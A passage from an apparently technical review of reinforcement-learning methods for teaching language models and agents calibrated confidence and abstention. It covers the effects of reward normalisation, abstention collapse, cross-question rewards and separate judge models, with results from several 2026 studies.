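|---|---|---|---|
| Any runs, first three steps | Difficulty, depth and foresight | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| The same, with each task's average confidence | Difficulty | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | Foresight and depth | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Attempts at the same task, same step number | Foresight | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

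The first three rows use only early steps because step number has almost no influence there. A score based on step number alone has an AUROC of 0.50 in the first three steps but 0.82 over whole runs, which is higher than any trained agent's AUROC.

Training improved the first row in all four versions. The improvement in the second row was statistically significant in one version. In the last two rows, which compare attempts at the same task, no version improved significantly or met the criterion that Hathidara had set in advance. Only 15 to 20 of the 128 tasks had both a successful and a failed attempt, so this part of the test has little power to detect an improvement, but the estimates also show little sign of one.

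The remaining benefit of training was that the agent recognized hard tasks earlier. In a small test of 64 tasks, the untrained agent's most likely output at the first step was a confidence of exactly 50% on every task. After training, first-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, although the agent had not yet seen the result of any action. This improvement had limited practical value, because an operator who attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence would have succeeded on about 35% of them, the same as before training.

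Live training in TextWorld was more promising. Early AUROC, comparing attempts at the same task, rose by 0.07 on tasks where both agents sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. But the trained agent's overall figure was 0.506, barely above the chance level of 0.5, and a control experiment didn't show whether the gain came from the confidence reward or from stating confidence more consistently. In WebShop, the live agent succeeded too rarely for a useful test.

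None of this would reduce the number of human reviews in the running example. In ALFWorld, 56% to 66% of the most confident tenth of early steps came from successful runs, up from 49%. At a threshold of 0.9, a person would still have to review those runs.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

All these methods account for error costs only later, when someone applies a threshold. The alternative is to train the model on the quiz reward, with 1 for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and let it choose when to abstain. The fine-tuning on stated costs used worked answers, but here the model must learn by trial and error that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when its probability of being right is above 0.9.

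In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach one model to follow any threshold. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold t at random, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). The model's refusal and error rates hardly changed with t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carried no penalty. The researchers blamed the noise from training on many thresholds at once.

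They got much better results by having the model always answer and state a confidence, with a reward equivalent to RLCR's. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 for a model trained only on correctness, and accuracy was slightly higher. The Brier score was 0.161, well below the 0.239 of a constant forecast. The critic, a second network that some training methods already use to predict the reward, also gave good forecasts. It had the lowest calibration error on these problems but transferred poorly to factual questions.

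*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for the failure. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight responses has two wrong answers and six abstentions. Each wrong answer earns −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9. After the division, the wrong answers count as −1.73 and the abstentions as +0.58 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It has an effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

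Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, work out what the model learns instead when it seldom answers. If one response in a group of eight is an answer and the rest are abstentions, that answer counts as +2.65 when right and −2.65 when wrong, whatever the intended penalty. Answering is then rewarded on average whenever it is right more than half the time, so a model trained with a penalty of 9 would learn a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.9. In the running example, that model would accept work with a 60% chance of success, which loses 4 units on average, compared with 1 for a review.

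### How abstention takes over

Removing the division doesn't solve everything. Che and colleagues show that a model can also stop answering altogether, including questions it would get right. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and v the log-odds of a. The training pushes v by

a(1 − a) × [gain − β(v − v₀)]

The gain is the average reward for answering. The second term is an anchor, which many training methods use to keep a model close to its original behaviour; v₀ is the original value of v, and β sets the anchor's strength. If answering loses points on average, v falls. As a approaches zero, so does the factor a(1 − a), which multiplies both the gain and the anchor, so the anchor's pull back towards v₀ weakens along with the downward push from the gain. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand.

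The collapse affects easy questions too because the model doesn't learn a separate decision for each question. With a penalty of 9, answering a question with a 97% chance of being right gains 0.7 points on average, and answering one with a 40% chance loses 5. One hard question therefore outweighs seven easy ones in its effect on anything the questions share, such as a general tendency to answer. The collapse requires this sharing, an explicit option to abstain, and a set of questions on which always answering loses points. At this penalty, always answering loses points on any set where the model is right less than 90% of the time.

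The problem can be hard to see in the training curve. Average reward starts below zero and rises towards zero as the model stops responding, which looks like steady progress.

Che and colleagues tested this on factual questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They tracked 500 questions that the model could usually answer. In all three training runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that ignored the rewards from hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had designed the mix of questions to meet the conditions for collapse, so the results show that this mechanism can cause collapse, but not how often it does so elsewhere.

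Their fix removes the decision to abstain from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the threshold for abstaining applies only when the model is in use. The reward is a Brier term plus a correctness reward with a weight above 1. If the weight is exactly 1, as in RLCR, the incentive to improve shrinks to zero on questions the model almost never gets right. The separated reward for search agents already meets the requirement of a weight above 1 when β₁ and β₂ are both 1.

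With the repair, the smaller model's share of accepted answers rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Its Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. If accuracy and Brier score cover the same questions, a constant forecast of 69% would have scored 0.21, so the model's confidence may have carried little information. The researchers read that confidence from the model's internal state instead of asking for a number, so they did not test stated confidence.

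### Making the target work in the prompt

He and colleagues kept abstention in training and instead fixed the reward by no longer dividing it by the standard deviation, so that a larger penalty has a larger effect. A penalty of 9 could then outweigh the training signal from lower thresholds, so they multiplied every reward by (1 − t)ᵇ and raised b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. At t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer falls from 9 to 0.9 over training, and the reward for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.1. The threshold doesn't change, because the ratio of penalty to reward stays the same.

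A model with 4 billion parameters now responded to the target t. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy among the answers it gave rose from 68% to 81%. It didn't collapse into always abstaining, perhaps because training included many low targets at which answering is worthwhile. But 81% is well short of the 90% target. In the running example, accepting those answers would cost about 1.9 units each, nearly twice the cost of a review.

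The researchers also compared the new method with RLCR, using an external threshold to turn RLCR's stated confidence into decisions. Neither method was consistently better. On an average score that penalizes wrong answers according to the target accuracy, RLCR did better with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), and the new method did better with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.188 against 0.146). On a set of obscure factual questions, the larger model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points with either method. RLCR also gave its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a payment team with a threshold of 0.98 and a documentation team with a threshold of 0.91 would accept the same answers.

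### Comparing answers across questions

RLCR compares each confidence with the outcome of a single answer. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this pushes confidence towards 0 or 1 and makes the most confident answers harder to rank, which matters most when errors are serious. Their method, CARE, pools 384 answers to 12 questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of several permitted error rates, it finds the confidence threshold that accepts the most answers without exceeding that rate. Right answers are rewarded for being above the threshold and penalized for being below it, while wrong answers are penalized above it and rewarded below it. If the threshold is 0.5, a right answer with a confidence of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.04, and a wrong one gets a penalty of 0.04. Other rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence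 values instead of round numbers.

| Share of answers the user could accept with at most 5% wrong | RLCR | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on other subjects | 12.3% | 23.6% |

Accuracy on mathematics was 73.1% with both RLCR and CARE, so the gain came from better ranking. The gain was less consistent with a smaller model from another family. After training on HotpotQA, that model's share on other subjects was 5.0% with CARE, compared with 7.8% with RLCR.

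The table also assumes the best threshold, chosen with knowledge of the test results, so a real operator would do somewhat worse. The operator has to set the threshold from past outcomes because CARE's main reward isn't a proper scoring rule. For a fixed threshold, the expected reward is highest at a confidence of 1 whenever the chance of being right is above one half, so a stated confidence of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of being right.

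Tan and colleagues instead change the weights and keep the rule proper. Their rewards range from ones that penalize underconfidence more to ones that penalize overconfidence more. One reward gives thresholds near 1 five times the weight of thresholds near 0, and another reverses those weights. When trained on HotpotQA and two sets of mathematics problems, the models tended to err in the direction that the reward penalized less.

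### Training a separate judge

A team could also leave the answering model unchanged. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, using factual questions. The reinforcement learning used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the tests used 0.65 and 0.85. Over three training runs, neither showing each question at all three thresholds nor tying the penalty to the stated threshold gave a reliable improvement. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points, and the reduction was almost the same when the penalty in training never varied.

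Terven and colleagues point out that, even without dividing by the standard deviation, only groups that mix answers and abstentions carry information about the error cost. When every response in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the difference. The training also used only 504 questions per run, so it doesn't show that the approach must fail.

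The separate judge learned from 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. On new questions from the same source, TriviaQA, it accepted 30.9% of answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Using the original model's recalibrated confidence instead led to accepting 20.2% of answers, of which 23.0% were wrong. AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.85, a gain that recalibration could not have produced. Training the judge three times took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve runs of reinforcement learning.

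The judge was much less reliable on another set of factual questions, NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.85, about a third of the answers it accepted were marked wrong, and at the thresholds tested, accepting none would have been better on average. Strict marking counted some valid answers as wrong, but a partial check by a human reviewer didn't change the conclusion.

The studies of abstention penalties, explicit targets, weighted rewards, cross-question rewards and separate judges all used questions that a program could mark immediately. Xuan and colleagues trained agents, as did Hathidara, but neither derived the reward from unequal error costs. No published experiment seems to have trained a coding agent with a penalty for failed patches and then measured how many reviews its forecasts save.
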